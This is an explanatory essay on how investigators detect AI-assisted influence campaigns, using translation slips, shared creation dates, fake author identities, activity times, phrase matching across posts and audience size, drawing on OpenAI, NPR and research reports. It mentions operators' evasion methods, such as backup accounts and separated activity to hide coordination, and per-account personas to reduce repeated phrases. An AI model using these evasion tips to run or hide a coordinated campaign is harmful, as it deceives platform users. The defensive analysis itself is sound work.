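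Translation leaves a different kind of trace. An article on the Burke Institute's website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The mistake suggests that the article was machine-translated from a Slavic language. It can't identify the author's country, and a better translation program would avoid the mistake.

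### Accounts that act together

Platforms and investigators can also look at how accounts behave, regardless of who or what wrote their posts. The X accounts that falsely accused ChatGPT of leaking their data had posted no text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to the Tech and Tariffs campaign because they repeatedly reposted the campaign's accounts. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted the post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

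Creation dates can be strong evidence of a common owner. In an operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, six Facebook Pages posed as Argentine news outlets, and all six were created on October 14–15, 2025. If six unrelated people each created a Page on a random day of the year, the chance that all six dates would fall on the same day or two consecutive days is about one in 100 billion. But an honest publisher might also create six local Pages at once, so the dates alone don't show deception. The evidence of deception was that one Page gave an editorial address in Argentina, while Facebook listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

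A false author can be easier to expose than an AI-written article. African news sites published commentary by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. A ChatGPT user in Russia had generated many pieces for the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found 53 articles under Godsin's name but no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

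Activity times can suggest where operators work. One group that drafted suspicious job offers to American officials and analysts used ChatGPT mostly during business hours in mainland China. Timing alone is weak evidence, since Singapore and Western Australia are in the same time zone and software can schedule posts for any hour.

Operators know about these methods. A work report from the Chinese data centre campaign recommended using backup accounts and keeping account activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Trokhymovych and colleagues call detection from account data and social networks ineffective against sophisticated AI bots, and add that platforms have made such data harder for researchers to obtain. Behavioural evidence is therefore most useful to the platforms, which can see login records and deleted accounts that outsiders cannot.

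### Whether mass posting is the hardest case

A short, crude comment is among the hardest texts to identify as AI-generated from its wording. A campaign of thousands of such comments may be easier to identify because an investigator can compare many posts.

Larger campaigns are easier to expose by searching for shared phrases, because ten times as many posts make about a hundred times as many pairs to compare. In the Argentine operation, written instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Fifty accounts following them would produce 1,000 posts a day, which form 499,500 pairs. Suppose a few prompts produced all the posts, giving any two a one in 10,000 chance of sharing a distinctive phrase. A search would then find about 50 matching pairs a day. If independent writers on the same subject share such a phrase once in ten million pairs, 1,000 of their posts a day would produce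 a match on only about one day in 20.

This evidence depends on how varied the posts are. *Full Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, notes that older fake accounts often copied material or misused slang, and that generative AI can write far more convincingly for a particular community. An operator who gives every account its own personality and examples will repeat fewer phrases. But the comments still have to push the same message, and they often link to the same page. In Fish Food, three Telegram channels posted three comments from one prompt, each linking to the same article accusing Germany of meddling in Moldova.

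Repetition shows that posts have a common source, but that source may be neither secret nor an AI model. Supporters of a petition copy its suggested text, and fans repeat slogans. A platform that removed every cluster of similar posts would silence these people too. The platform would need further evidence, such as false locations or several accounts controlled by one person, before treating a cluster as an influence operation.

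Mass posting also seems to achieve little by itself. OpenAI rated the Tech and Tariffs campaign at the lowest of six levels of impact, and none of the anti-Takaichi videos it found had more than four views. One prompt produced all six Fish Food tweets, but their views ranged from 57 to over 150,000. The most viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least viewed from an account with 827. A moderator with limited time would do better to investigate accounts with large audiences than to search for the posts that sound most like AI.

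NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that influence campaigns appeared to reach more people when they placed false stories in the press than when they relied on fake accounts. In the Iranian campaign, seven invented journalists published nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one every five days, so no burst of activity revealed the campaign. A classifier might well have flagged the long articles that the operators used ChatGPT to improve. But many honest journalists who write in a second language also use AI to improve their drafts, so an editor would have learned more by asking the writer for a video call.

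An influence operation may not need AI for its main texts. According to Antoniuk, Russian operatives appeared to use a false identity to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was the recruits' own research, which even a perfect detector would have classified as human.
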